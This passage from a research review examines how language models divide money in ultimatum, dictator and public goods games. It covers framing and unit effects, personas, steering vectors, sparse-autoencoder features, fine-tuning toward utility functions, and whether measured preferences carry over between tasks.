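Araujo and Uhlig's adviser prompt does not include a goal, which makes it a better test of role. They had six models play the ultimatum game with pots of $10, $100, $1,000 and $10,000. As proposer, the model either played for itself or advised a person, and the responder was either a person or another AI. In separate questions, the models gave the lowest share they would accept or would advise a person to accept.

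The first and last columns below are averages over all versions. The middle three show how the offer changed, in percentage points, with the other conditions held constant.

| Model | Average offer | Pot ten times larger | Advising a person | Responder is a person | Lowest acceptable share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | +0.1 | −10.2 | +6.8 | 0.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2% | +5.7 | −1.1 | −23.6 | 11.8% |
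| DeepSeek-R1 32B (distilled) | 33.1% | −4.8 | −12.8 | +27.2 | 16.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1% | −6.0 | −71.6 | −1.8 | 10.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3% | −5.5 | +0.9 | +6.6 | 46.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9% | −15.6 | −5.3 | +12.9 | 36.3% |

Llama 3.3 offered about 72 points less when it advised a person than when it played for itself. The role alone seems to matter, although the lower offer might reflect a reasonable assumption that a user who asks for help wants to keep much of the money.

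The effects of role and opponent also depend on each other, so the averages for each pairing, calculated from the paper's most detailed regression, are easier to interpret.

| Model | For itself, against an AI | For itself, against a person | Advising a person, against an AI | Advising a person, against a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7% | 18% | 1% | 4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 28% | 20% | 43% | 3% |
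| DeepSeek-R1 32B (distilled) | 30% | 50% | 10% | 48% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 97% | 73% | 3% | 18% |

The DeepSeek model offered people about half, whoever was proposing, and offered AIs less. It does not necessarily care more about people, because a proposer who cares only about money would also offer them more if it expected people to reject low offers and AIs to accept them. The same explanation works for GPT-5 mini. It fails for Llama 3.3, which gave almost everything to other AIs, because it is hard to imagine a responder who would reject an even split but accept 97 percent. It also fails for Gemma 3, which advised people to offer 43 percent to an AI but only 3 percent to another person.

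Many of the models' written reasons describe rejection as the main danger and generosity as the safest way to avoid it. Mistral, for instance, advised a person to offer an AI 9 dollars out of 10. Araujo and Uhlig warn that such reasons do not reliably explain how a model arrived at its offer, and the DeepSeek model's answers support this. It advised people to offer an AI 10 percent, but as an AI responding to a person it demanded more than that at every pot size, so a person who followed its advice when playing against it would have received nothing.

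As responders, most of the models accepted low offers. Llama 3.3's lowest acceptable share averaged 10 percent, which implies an envy coefficient of 0.125, far below the human mean of 0.63 for strategic games. But that average combines a minimum of about 28 percent when both players were AIs with one of about 3 percent otherwise. Llama 3.2 showed the opposite pattern, demanding at least half except when it played for itself against another AI. An envy coefficient estimated from one of these pairings would be a poor guide to the others.

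### Does the size of the pot matter?

Under the Fehr-Schmidt formula, the size of the pot should not affect the share a player gives, because multiplying every payoff by ten also multiplies the utility of every split by ten. But people offer somewhat smaller shares when the sum is large. Four of the six models Araujo and Uhlig tested did the same, while Gemma 3 offered a larger share and GPT-5 mini's share did not change.

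Newer models do not follow the human pattern closely either. In *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026) gave ten models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the instructions from a 2011 experiment in Indian villages. The pot in that experiment ranged from 20 to 20,000 rupees, and they added a pot of 200,000. Only Gemini 1.5 Pro offered a steadily smaller share as the pot grew, and its average offer was 2 percent. The shares offered by most of the other models rose and fell with no clear trend.

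The instructions in that experiment explained why a proposer who wants money should offer as little as possible. Villagers offered 19 percent on average, about half the usual 40 percent. GPT-5.1 offered 45 percent, Sonnet 4.5 offered 37, Opus 4.1 offered 20 and DeepSeek-R1 offered 4. The explanation did not make all the models selfish, but without a version that omits it, we can't say how much it lowered anyone's offer.

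Polachek and colleagues varied two other details. When the prompt gave the model 493 rupees before the game, nine of the ten models offered less. If anything, inequity aversion predicts the opposite, because a player who already has money is further ahead. The villagers showed no significant effect of earlier earnings. When the researchers added "Respond as if you are human" near the end of the prompt, seven models offered more, even though the prompt already opened with nearly the same instruction.

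### Units, abbreviations and system prompts

If rewording the instructions changes a model's answer but not the social situation, the cause cannot be a different view of what is fair. Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025), in *Benevolent Dictators?*, looked for such effects in the dictator game. They wrote ten neutral versions of the instructions and ran each one ten times on eight models, including DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini. They then varied the amount, the unit (including litres of water and kilograms of rice) and the system prompt one at a time, with eight options for each.

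An even split was still the most common answer for most models. When models did not split evenly, they usually gave away more than half, with Qwen 2.5 7B the main exception. Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3 stayed close to an even split almost throughout. Gemini 2.0 Flash's choices varied much more. Unlike people, it gave away a larger share when the amount was larger, and it was far more generous when the unit was written as "BTC" than as "Bitcoin".

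Short system prompts such as "You are a helpful assistant" made little difference, but longer ones of the kind that companies use for their own chatbots sometimes changed the models' choices. DeepSeek's system prompt made several models more generous, including GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini, and Grok's had a similar effect. Claude's had no significant effect on any model. These results are good evidence that system prompts can matter, but Einwiller and colleagues plot the shifts without estimating their size. Their text also lists Llama 3 both among the models that changed and among those that did not.

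A model may also misread a label. Araujo and Uhlig told their models that there was an amount "to distribute" and then asked for the amounts to "keep" and "distribute", so a model could mistakenly enter the whole amount in the "distribute" field. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) includes prompts that could help detect such mistakes. The model chooses the "allocation for the other player" out of 100 dollars in one version and the "payment received by the other player" in another. A model that interprets both labels correctly should give the same answer.

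### The recipient's political party

People give more to members of their own group, even when the group has nothing to do with the money. In an American dictator game from 2014, Democrats and Republicans gave members of their own party an average of $0.67 more than members of the other party. In a similar study from 2019, the gap was $2.40. The researchers in the 2019 study attributed the increase to growing hostility between the parties.

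Moon, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans*, reproduced both gaps with models trained to predict text but not further trained as assistants. They gave each simulated participant a long life story matched to the demographics of a real participant. They also stated the year of the study and used a filter to keep the answers consistent with the person's identity. With Mistral Small, the gaps were $0.72 and $2.38.

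The simulation mixed features of the two studies, for instance by giving the 2014 participants the 2019 instructions. On average, switching to the 2019 instructions widened the gap by $1.18, while moving the date from 2014 to 2019 widened it by $0.40 and changing the participants had almost no effect. The 2019 instructions ended with a reminder, in bold, of the other player's party. If people react as the simulated participants did, much of the apparent rise in hostility between the two studies came from the wording of the instructions.

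That conclusion needs an experiment with real people. The close match also depended on how the researchers prompted the model. Without the stated year and the consistency filter, the gaps were only 0.33 and 1.14 dollars. The filter works partly by repeating the participant's group membership, which could strengthen favouritism. In the simulation of the 2014 study, the model matched the gap more closely than it matched the gifts themselves, which were about 0.70 dollars too high. Because these models were imitating particular Americans, the results don't show whether an assistant such as Claude or ChatGPT favours one party when it divides money as itself.

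### Induced emotion

Models tend to reject more unfair ultimatum offers when a prompt describes them as sad or disgusted, as people feeling those emotions do. *Sparks of Rationality*, which reported this, also tested whether sadness makes a model give more in the dictator game, as some experiments find in people. It focused most closely on Qwen3-4B, a small model that reasons before it answers. The researchers induced emotions either by describing a feeling in the prompt or by directly changing the model's internal activity, adding a pattern of numbers associated with that feeling.

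Sadness made the model give more. Emotions described in the prompt often had extreme effects. In a separate gambling task, for instance, even mild fear stopped the model from gambling at all. Changing the model's internal activity instead produced smaller shifts that looked more like people's but were less reliable.

The prompts seem to have worked so well because the model treated the emotion as an instruction about how to behave. In one example, it reasons that the user wants it to show fear and that it should therefore avoid gambles. A sad person in an experiment gets no such instruction, so similar results in people and models may have different causes.

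The effects did not extend to every kind of giving. In one line of human research, angry people allot less to welfare recipients and sad people allot more. Emotional prompts did not consistently change how much assistance the model gave. Changing its internal activity raised the amount for both sadness and anger, which for anger is the opposite of the human finding.

### Changes that made little difference

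Cook and colleagues gave the same models two versions of the yen prompt, one with the user's best friend as the buyer and one with an acquaintance. For the four models whose answers varied at all, the average discount differed by 2 points or less between the versions. The estimates for the two Phi 4 reasoning models rule out an extra discount for the best friend of more than about 3 points, but those for OLMo 2 and Phi 4 are less precise and do not rule out one of 6 to 11 points.

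The ranking of fairness standards also changed little when Han and colleagues replaced the pirates in their scenario with siblings or refugees. Nor did the division of goods change much when Cookson and colleagues varied the setting. Small changes to the question mattered more. In Han and colleagues' study, models approved of fewer shares when the word "fair" replaced "acceptable", though the large reasoning models reacted less. Models also approved of fewer shares when asked about the whole allocation instead of only their own share.

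If changing the description doesn't change a model's choice, the model may be applying a consistent standard of fairness, or it may be failing to respond to a relevant difference. Many people would give a sibling or a best friend better terms than a competitor or an acquaintance. A model that treats them all alike is consistent, but it may be less sensitive to social context than people are.

### How much does framing change people's choices?

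Descriptions also affect people's choices. Telle and Tjøtta (2023), in *Context and Preferences for Equality in the Spectator Game*, asked 206 Americans, acting as spectators, to divide 4 dollars between two workers after a lottery had given it all to one of them. In the basic version, spectators typed the amount to transfer to the loser, which could be zero. In the other, they first ticked either "I want to redistribute" or "I do not want to redistribute", and only those who chose to redistribute typed an amount.

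The extra option left the possible outcomes unchanged, but the share of spectators who transferred nothing rose from 12.3 to 38.0 percent. The average transfer fell from 42 to 25 percent of the money, and the share who split it evenly fell from 41.5 to 31.0 percent. The extra option may have given people an excuse to avoid an awkward decision, or a way to finish the survey faster. Telle and Tjøtta also suggest that it made leaving the lottery result alone seem more proper. They compare this with human dictator games, in which people share less when they can opt out of the decision.

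This 17-point shift in the average is about as large as the changes that the yen disguise produced in OLMo 2 and the two Phi 4 reasoning models. In the dictator game, revealing family names raised people's gifts by 9 points. Llama 3.3's 72-point shift is far larger, but it is the most extreme result from six models, and a few of the models in these studies barely moved. Models as a group do not clearly react more strongly than people, but some differ from people by reacting to details that should not matter, such as the abbreviation of a currency.

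### Unstable preferences or different situations?

Some researchers take framing effects as evidence that models have no stable preferences to measure. Alternatively, a new description may present a different social situation, in which a different answer is appropriate. Han and colleagues make this argument about their two questions, "Is your share acceptable?" and "Would you like to swap?", which they regard as different decisions rather than two wordings of one decision.

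The idea of a proper answer can be made precise. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) draws on a theory in which dictators pay a psychological cost for departing from a norm. The cost depends on the size of the departure and on how strongly the person tends to follow rules. In a simple version, a dictator who gives a share p has utility

U(p) = (1 − p) − φ · (N − p)²

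where N is the share that the norm requires and φ is the strength of rule-following. The best choice is to give N − 1/(2φ), or nothing if that is negative. With φ = 5, the dictator gives 10 points less than the norm requires, which means 40 percent if the proper gift is half and 10 percent if it is 20 percent. If the norm for selling currency is to charge the market price, N is zero and so is the discount. The dictator's character, φ, is the same in all three cases, but a researcher who fitted the Fehr-Schmidt formula would find different guilt coefficients.

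This account fits many of the larger shifts, since an adviser owes something to the client and a currency sale is not a windfall to share. It cannot explain why Gemini gave more when the unit was written as "BTC" rather than "Bitcoin", or why repeating an instruction raised offers, because no norm of sharing depends on such things. It also does not easily explain why Gemma 3 advised people to be far more generous to an AI than to another person. The claim that models have no stable preferences is also too broad, since Claude 3 Haiku kept splitting evenly across different amounts, units and system prompts. The right explanation probably differs between models, and both may be partly true for any one model.

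To separate the two explanations, researchers could measure the norm by asking people how appropriate each possible gift or discount is under each description, then compare the models' choices with those ratings. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* already collects such judgements for the dictator and ultimatum games, separately for humans and for models acting on someone's behalf. If a model has a steady tendency to follow norms, its choices should change with the ratings. If its choices also differ between descriptions that people rate the same, part of its behaviour is a reaction to wording alone.

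A simpler test would keep the plain split and change only who owns the money, describing the pot as a joint windfall, the model's own earnings or the recipient's property. If ownership explains the effect of the yen disguise, the model should give much less of its own earnings than of a windfall, even though nothing in the prompt resembles a sale.

Researchers could also show a model two descriptions side by side, point out that the payoffs are identical, and ask what it would choose in each. A model that treats splitting a pot and selling yen as substantively different should still give different answers and be able to explain why, but it should give the same answer for "BTC" and "Bitcoin". The "BTC" and "Bitcoin" pair is an important control, since a model might make any two answers match just because the researcher seemed to want it.

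## Can a model's concern for others be changed on purpose?

Writing "BTC" instead of "Bitcoin" in a prompt unintentionally changes how much a model gives. Researchers have also changed this deliberately by giving instructions, editing a model's internal activity while it answers, and training it further. Each method works at least some of the time, and a single word in the prompt can more than halve a gift. It is harder to show that these methods change the model's concern for others, rather than the role it is playing or the numbers it tends to print.

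### Personas and direct instructions

Cook and colleagues had seven models play the dictator game as each of 60 fictional Americans, such as a 54-year-old secretary in Dallas, drawn from a dataset NVIDIA released in 2025. With about 25,000 answers per model, the choice of persona explained 65 percent of the variation in Gemma 3's gifts (the paper's text gives 69), but only 1 to 6 percent for the other six models. Gemma 3 kept more when its persona had studied business, education or a technical subject. Moving the persona description between the system prompt and the user's message changed Gemma 3's average gift by 18.5 percentage points.

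These percentages compare personas, so they miss any effect that all personas share. Gemma 3 gives nothing without a persona and usually something with one, and the regression would not detect a similar shift in the other models if there were one. The biographies also contain little about how much the person likes to share, so a model that gives the same amount whether it plays a secretary or an accountant isn't necessarily ignoring them. Mistral Small 3.1, playing an accountant called Kathleen, offered 45 percent and justified this by her professional values, so the persona seems to have changed its reasons more than the amount.

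Personas that describe how someone behaves may do better. *Bias-Adjusted LLM Agents for Human-Like Decision-Making via Behavioral Economics* (2025) built personas from 6 or 21 behavioral traits measured in real people, and these personas brought the way models played the ultimatum game closer to human data.

Direct instructions are simpler and can have large effects. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, with prompts that differed in one word. When dividing 100 dollars, the model gave away an average of 46.4 percent as a "decision maker", 49.1 percent as a "generous decision maker" and 22.1 percent as a "selfish decision maker". "Generous" had little effect because the model already gave nearly half and apparently treats an even split as generous.

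Early models could not always follow such instructions. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Serve as Rational Players in Game Theory?*, told three OpenAI models to favor equality, joint income, their own income or the other player's income, then offered them pairs of splits. When told to favor the other player, GPT-3 chose the matching split once in 30 attempts and GPT-4 did so every time. (The printed payoffs for the selfish and altruistic splits look swapped, probably by mistake.)

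A model that passes such a test can identify what an altruist would choose, but it may not have altruistic preferences when nobody gives it a role. Instructions also can't give a model a skill it lacks. GPT-4o, for example, rarely found equal allocations of goods even when Hosseini and Khanna told it that it cared about equality.

### Adding a direction to the internal activity

A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which turns one long list of numbers (the model's internal activity) into another. A control vector is a list of the same length that researchers add to this activity to push the model's answers in a chosen direction. Cook and colleagues built theirs as follows.

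1. They wrote pairs of prompts that were identical except for a few words. In one pair, the model was "a rationally optimizing agent" or "a fair and equitable agent", and the rest of the prompt described a currency trader who could offer a buyer a discount.
2. They ran the model on both prompts and recorded the activity in each layer.
3. They subtracted the activity for the fair prompt from the activity for the rational one. Using many pairs with different synonyms makes the result depend less on any one wording.
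4. While the model answered a new prompt, they added the difference, multiplied by a chosen strength, to the activity in each layer.

Suppose the activity were only two numbers, (3, 1) for the fair prompt and (1, 2) for the rational one. The control vector is then (−2, 1). If a new prompt produces (2, 2), adding the vector at a strength of 0.5 gives (1, 2.5), which is closer to the rational prompt's activity. A strength of −0.5 gives (3, 1.5), which is closer to the fair prompt's.

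Cook and colleagues collected about 100 answers at each strength of the vector from Phi 4, Mistral Small 3.2, Gemma 3 and OLMo 2. In the ordinary dictator game, positive strengths moved offers towards zero and negative strengths moved them towards half. Even Gemma 3 moved towards equal splits at extreme strengths. The vector came from a story about currency trading, so its effect in this game cannot depend on the details of that story.

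The paper shows the shifts only as plots and does not compare them with the effect of a random vector of the same size. The prompts also contrast fairness with rational optimization, so the vector may partly represent careful calculation instead of selfishness. A pair such as "selfish" and "generous" would isolate selfishness better.

Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, derived their vector from situations less like the game. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 50 moral dilemmas about matters such as charity, volunteering and helping coworkers, and had Qwen 2.5 7B answer each one under altruistic and non-altruistic instructions. They then took the average difference in activity between the two sets of answers in one of Qwen's 28 layers. When they added this vector in the dictator game, the average gift rose from 15 dollars out of 100 to as much as 55.

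An average above 50 means that, in at least some answers, the model kept less than it gave the recipient. Inequity aversion cannot explain such gifts, so this vector seems to produce something closer to altruism than to a preference for equality.

Subtracting the vector did not reliably make the model selfish. Gifts fell slightly at first, but at strengths beyond −2 they rose again. Sun and Zhang suggest that altruism and selfishness may lie along different directions. The rise might also be a sign that steering had damaged the model, since under strong steering in either direction its answers became less coherent and sometimes mixed English with Chinese.

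Their results also show why researchers should measure choices as well as words. In one game, the model had cost another player 100 dollars and could pay compensation. Strong steering tripled the altruism rating that another model gave its answers, but raised the payment by only half. A similar vector for forgiveness made the model sound more forgiving but send less money to a player who had betrayed it.

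### The features behind "generous" and "selfish"

A control vector shifts a model along every difference between two prompts at once. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* tries to separate these differences with a sparse autoencoder, a second program that represents the model's activity as a combination of a few features from a very large set. Each feature is a direction in the activity, and many correspond to a recognizable idea.

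The researchers ran Llama 3.1 8B on the "generous" and "selfish" prompts, subtracted one prompt's activity from the other's in each layer, and scored each feature by how far the difference pointed in its direction. They repeated this with eight more pairs of prompts that varied the sum of money, the wording or the adjectives (for instance, "prosocial" and "egoistic"). They kept only features that ranked among the top 1,000 in their layer and pointed the same way for all nine pairs, then selected the 2,048 with the highest average scores, about one in 4,000 of all features. Most of these were in the middle layers.

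They then checked which ordinary test questions activated the features. They labelled 327 features "System 1" because these were relatively more active on quick judgements, such as whether a film review is positive. Another 328, labelled "System 2", were more active on problems that need several steps of reasoning, such as school mathematics. The labels describe only this pattern and don't show that the model has two modes of thought.

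To test whether the features affect giving, the researchers swapped the features' values between the two prompts, a method called activation patching. They gave the model the "generous" prompt but set the chosen features to the values they had under the "selfish" one.

| Features given their "selfish" values | Change in average gift under the "generous" prompt |
|---|---|
| 328 System 2 features | −10.3 points |
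| 327 System 1 features | −1.0 points |
| Random features from the rest of the 2,048 | −0.6 points |

The System 2 features alone account for more than a third of the 27-point difference between the prompts. Swapping values the other way, from the "generous" prompt into the "selfish" one, raised gifts in a similar pattern. Swapping both groups of features together had nearly the same effect as swapping all 2,048.

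The random features are a useful control because they show that changing an arbitrary few hundred features linked to the two prompts is not enough. But they may have been a weak comparison, since about three quarters of the features in the rest of the list, judging by the group sizes, were rarely active on the test questions. A better control would match the random features by strength of activity as well as number.

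The researchers also looked at which words each feature makes more likely. Swapping features linked to strategy, such as those that promote "split" or "zero", changed gifts substantially, while swapping features linked to sentiment, such as "sad" or "happy", had little effect. Because most of the sentiment features were negative, the researchers suggest that the model's giving may come more from avoiding guilt than from enjoying generosity, but the small effect of those features makes this unlikely.

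Finally, they combined the 655 System 1 and System 2 features into one vector and added it under the neutral prompt, which doesn't call the model generous or selfish. Amplifying the generous direction moved gifts towards an even split, and reversing it moved them towards zero. The same vector worked in other games. In the trust game, an investor sends money that triples on the way to a recipient, who may return some of it. As the investor, the model sent 16.4 percent of its money without steering, 43.2 percent when steered towards generosity and 2.8 percent when steered towards selfishness. The vector also raised contributions to a common pot and offers in the ultimatum game.

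These experiments show that changing the features is enough to change how much the model gives, but not that the features produce its usual gift of 46 percent. To test that, the researchers would need to switch the features off under the neutral prompt and see whether the model stops giving.

### Altruism, a word or a number?

The vector does not depend on the word "generous", since the features had to respond in the same way to several adjectives and the final vector worked with a prompt that contained none of them. It could still represent an instruction to play a giving character, because every pair of prompts assigned such a role. *Sparks of Rationality* similarly found that a model treated emotions as instructions about how to behave.

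A more serious possibility is that the vector represents numbers. In all nine pairs of prompts, the model's answer was the amount for the other player, so a larger number always meant a larger gift. In the other games, a larger number likewise means a bigger contribution, a bigger investment or a higher demand for fairness. Some of the features also promote specific answers. One in layer 23 most strongly promotes "split" and "50", and one in layer 28 promotes "zero" and "0". Adding or removing such features could change the amount the model answers with, without changing how it weighs the other player's payoff.

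As a control, the researchers applied the vector to three puzzles with numerical answers. In one, a bat and a ball cost 12 dollars together and the bat costs 10 dollars more, so the ball costs 1 dollar. The answers hardly changed, so the vector doesn't distort every number the model prints. But a vector strong enough to shift an open choice between 0 and 50 may still be too weak to change a puzzle answer the model is confident about. Dividing 100 dollars between a safe and a risky investment would be a harder test, since it has no single right answer and affects nobody else. The researchers ran this task too, but to explore a possible link between social and risk preferences, and they plotted the result without interpreting it.

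A simple way to separate the two explanations is to ask the model how much it would keep. A vector for generosity should lower that number, while a vector for larger numbers should raise it. Sun and Zhang's vector is less open to this objection because it came from written answers to moral dilemmas.

Steering towards generosity raised the smallest offer that the model would accept as the responder in the ultimatum game. If the vector does represent a preference, this suggests a preference for equality rather than altruism. An altruist should accept lower offers, because rejecting an offer also takes money from the proposer. Someone who dislikes unequal payoffs should give more as a dictator and demand more as a responder, as this model did.

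*Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (Fan, Murugan and colleagues, 2026) uses "altruism" for the opposite behavior, counting a responder as altruistic if it accepts an ultimatum offer and not if it rejects one. By that standard, a responder who cares only about its own money counts as fully altruistic, because it accepts any positive offer. The model tested, Llama 3.3 70B, normally began to accept at about 30 tokens out of 100, which corresponds to an envy coefficient of 0.75. When told to be altruistic, it accepted an offer of 10, which implies a coefficient of at most 0.125.

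They also trained a probe, a simple formula that predicts from the model's internal activity whether it will accept an offer, and steered the model along the probe's direction. This moved the acceptance threshold systematically for targets from 30 to 60 tokens. But a responder with a threshold of 60 rejects an even split, which no level of envy in the Fehr-Schmidt formula can explain. The probe was trained on the model's own acceptances and rejections, so its direction probably corresponds to saying yes or no.

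The study does show that working inside the model has one practical advantage over prompting, which is finer control. In a gambling task, telling the model to be "barely" risk-taking did nothing, while telling it to be "slightly" risk-taking made it gamble for very small prizes. Changing the activity of individual features moved its choices more gradually. The advantage was smaller in the ultimatum game, because prompts with worked examples could also shift the threshold in steps.

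### Training towards a chosen utility function

Further training changes the model itself, so the new behavior should need no special prompt. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o to follow explicit utility functions. One version was purely self-interested. The other gave equal weight to its own payoff and to what it would earn if the other player used the same strategy, an idea the researchers take from Kant. The weight on this second part is called κ.

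For each version, the researchers wrote 400 examples based on a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first. Each player can cooperate or defect. Defecting earns a player more, but if both defect, both end up worse off than if both cooperate. The researchers used a computer to work out the best strategy for each set of payoffs, then trained GPT-4o on the reasoning and the answer. They tested the trained model on that game, a trust game and an ultimatum game, and estimated its preferences from all three.

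| | Envy (α) | Guilt (β) | Kantian weight (κ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| GPT-4o before training | 0.04 | 0.61 | 0.05 |
| Trained on self-interest (target: 0, 0, 0) | −0.03 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Trained on moral preferences (target: 0, 0, 0.5) | −0.01 | 0.44 | 0.41 |

Most of the estimates moved towards their targets, and the guilt coefficient of the self-interested version fell by almost two thirds. Describing the two kinds of player in the system prompt had worked less well, and both descriptions still produced high levels of cooperation. That comparison favors training, though, because the prompts were short while the training used hundreds of worked examples.

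The individual choices are much less convincing than the coefficients. In one version of the ultimatum game, the responder could accept 15 points out of 100 or reject the offer and get 10, so a self-interested player would accept. People accepted 81 percent of the time and the original GPT-4o 54 percent, but the version trained to maximize its own payoff never accepted. Its estimated envy is still close to zero, so the fitted formula describes these rejections very poorly.

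In the prisoner's dilemma, the same version always cooperated when it moved first and always defected when it moved second, whatever the payoffs. Given its stated beliefs about the other player, defecting first would have given it a higher expected payoff. Lu and colleagues think it may have cooperated because that was the best first move in many of their training examples. The model may have learned a common answer instead of how to work out the best move. The moral version also departed from its target. Lu and colleagues expect a Kantian player to propose unequal splits and accept any offer, but the model always proposed an even split and accepted only about half of the unequal offers.

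Other work also suggests that training on one game carries over unevenly to others. *Strategy, Not Payoffs* (2026) trained 49 models on one game at a time towards equilibrium play, in which each player responds optimally to the other, and tested them on other games. The pairing of training game and test game explained 77.1 percent of the variation in how much the training helped, and the choice of model explained 2.8 percent. Equilibrium play is a skill, not a distributional preference, but a preference taught through a single game could also carry over unevenly. In *MoralReason* (2025), reinforcement learning moved models towards utilitarian or duty-based answers to moral dilemmas, but the dilemmas did not involve dividing payoffs.

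Neither of Lu and colleagues' targets included inequity aversion, so their study does not show whether training can instill it. A direct attempt would train a model on choices that follow from, say, a guilt coefficient of 0.4, then vary how much the other player receives for each dollar the model gives up, using amounts that were not in training. While it is ahead, the model should give money away when the other player receives more than $1.50 per dollar, and keep everything when the other player receives less. A model that had only learned to print "50" or "0" would not switch between keeping and giving at $1.50.

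## Does a preference measured in one task predict choices in another?

A guilt coefficient estimated from a dictator game is useful mainly if it helps predict what the model will do elsewhere, such as when it works with a partner or manages a shared budget. If it predicts only choices in more dictator games, it is a summary of the model's answers, with little reason to call it a preference. A good fit within one task doesn't show that the estimate will predict choices in another. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found several models' choices coherent enough to estimate their attitudes to risk, but left open whether those attitudes persist in other economic settings.

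Abels and colleagues ran the most direct test so far for social preferences. They gave their battery of fifteen instruments to three recent models that anyone can download (Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B) and had the same models play three games.

### Three games and one formula

In each game, the model plays with one partner for one to five rounds. Each round, both players get 10 tokens and simultaneously choose a number from 0 to 10. The partner is a script that follows a rule given in the prompt, such as always choosing 5 or copying the model's last choice.

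In the public goods game, each player chooses how much to contribute. A contribution benefits both players but costs the contributor more than they get back. In the collective-risk game, both players may lose part of what they kept if their contributions fall short of a threshold. In the common-pool game, each player chooses how much effort to put into harvesting a shared stock, which can collapse. Choices can also help or harm the environment by a stated number of units, without affecting anyone's earnings.

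The formula used for the battery also covers the three games. In full, with the environment included, it is:

U = m · [(1 − a) · X + a · Y] − q · |X − Y| + e · E

X is the model's total earnings, Y is its partner's, and E is the environmental outcome. The weights on money (m), the payoff gap (q) and the environment (e) add up to 1 when q is taken as an absolute value. q is negative for someone who likes gaps. Altruism (a) is the share of the money weight that goes to the partner's earnings.

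In a single round of the public goods game, each contributed token returns 0.6 tokens to the contributor and 0.8 to the other player. The partner always contributes 5, and the environment is not affected.

| Model contributes | Model earns | Partner earns | Total | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 8 | 22 | 6 |
| 5 | 12 | 12 | 24 | 0 |
| 10 | 10 | 16 | 26 | 6 |

Each token contributed costs the model 0.4 and gives the partner 0.8. A selfish model (a = 0, q = 0) contributes nothing. A model that values both players' earnings equally (a = 0.5, q = 0) contributes all 10 tokens, because each one raises the total. A model that values only its own earnings and a smaller gap between the players' earnings, with equal weight on each, contributes 5. Each of the first 5 tokens narrows the gap by 1.2, which outweighs the 0.4 loss, and each later token widens it.

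Concern for the environment can look like altruism. If each token contributed also added 0.6 environmental units, a model that placed no weight on its partner's payoff would still contribute everything as long as e was more than two thirds of m. In some scenarios, contributions therefore harm the environment, so that altruism and environmental concern favor opposite choices.

A selfish model that plans ahead can also look altruistic. Suppose a game has two rounds, and in the second the partner copies the model's first contribution. Each token the model contributes in the first round lowers its payoff in that round by 0.4 but raises its payoff in the second by 0.8. A selfish model that plans ahead therefore contributes 10 tokens in the first round and none in the second. A selfish model that considers only the current round contributes nothing in either.

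For this reason, Abels and colleagues estimated the weights together with several features of the model's decision-making: how often it considers only the current round, how much it discounts later rounds, whether it tends to repeat its last choice, how noisy its choices are, and how often it picks at random. At a plausible noise setting (a precision of 20 in the paper's units), the model with a = 0.5 in the example would contribute all 10 tokens only a third of the time, though it would contribute zero tokens in less than 1 percent of cases. The researchers acknowledge that the data do not always uniquely separate preferences from these other features.

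### Generous in the menus, selfish in the games

Without instructions about what to value, all three models gave roughly equal weight to their own and the other person's payoff in the fifteen instruments, but their estimated altruism was close to zero in all three games. They also gave the environment much less weight in the games than in the instruments, especially in the common-pool game, where all three gave it almost no weight. The weight on the payoff gap was close to zero in both the instruments and the games.

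Different weights can sometimes lead to the same choices, so the researchers also checked whether the battery could predict what the models did. They used only the last round of each game. In every game, all three models earned more for themselves than the weights from the battery implied. The difference was especially large for Muse and Qwen in the public goods game, where they kept most of the money and their partners earned little. Short-sightedness can't explain these differences, because there is no future to plan for in a last round.

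The partner often did well in the other two games, but this is weak evidence of altruism. Preventing a shared loss protects both players, and harvesting too much lowers the harvester's own returns, so a selfish player may help the partner just by pursuing its own payoff.

The gap between the battery and the games has at least two possible explanations, neither of which the study tests. First, most of the social menus print both people's payoffs side by side, while in a game the model has to work out the partner's earnings from the rules. A model may consider another person's payoff mainly when the prompt states it. Second, a partner who follows an announced rule resembles a computer program, and the model may give no weight to a program's earnings. Listing both players' earnings for each possible choice in the game would test the first explanation, and describing the partner as a person who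 has committed to a rule would help test the second.

### Instructed preferences carry over better

Abels and colleagues also gave the models 24 personas, 23 of which had definite target weights. A typical persona tells the model that it cares deeply about equality in material outcomes and that neither person's payoff matters for its own sake. The table shows average estimates for some of the targets.

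| Instructed weight | Target | Estimate from the games | Estimate from the instruments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism (a) | 0 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Altruism (a) | 1 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Payoff gap (q) | −0.5 | −0.27 | −0.34 |
| Payoff gap (q) | 1 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Money (m) | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| Money (m) | 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Money (m) | 1 | 0.98 | 0.63 |

The correlation between targets and estimates was 0.92 in the collective-risk game, 0.89 in the public goods game, 0.87 in the common-pool game and 0.83 in the battery. These correlations are high partly because many of the targets are extreme, so a model that could only distinguish "not at all" from "a great deal" would also score well. The intermediate targets were much harder to recover, and in the games a money weight of one third was practically indistinguishable from one half. The instructions may be part of the problem, since they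 describe the balance in words and two readers could easily understand "care deeply" differently.

The setting mattered even for an extreme persona. Models told to care only about the environment had an average environmental weight of 0.99 in the collective-risk game but 0.42 in the common-pool game.

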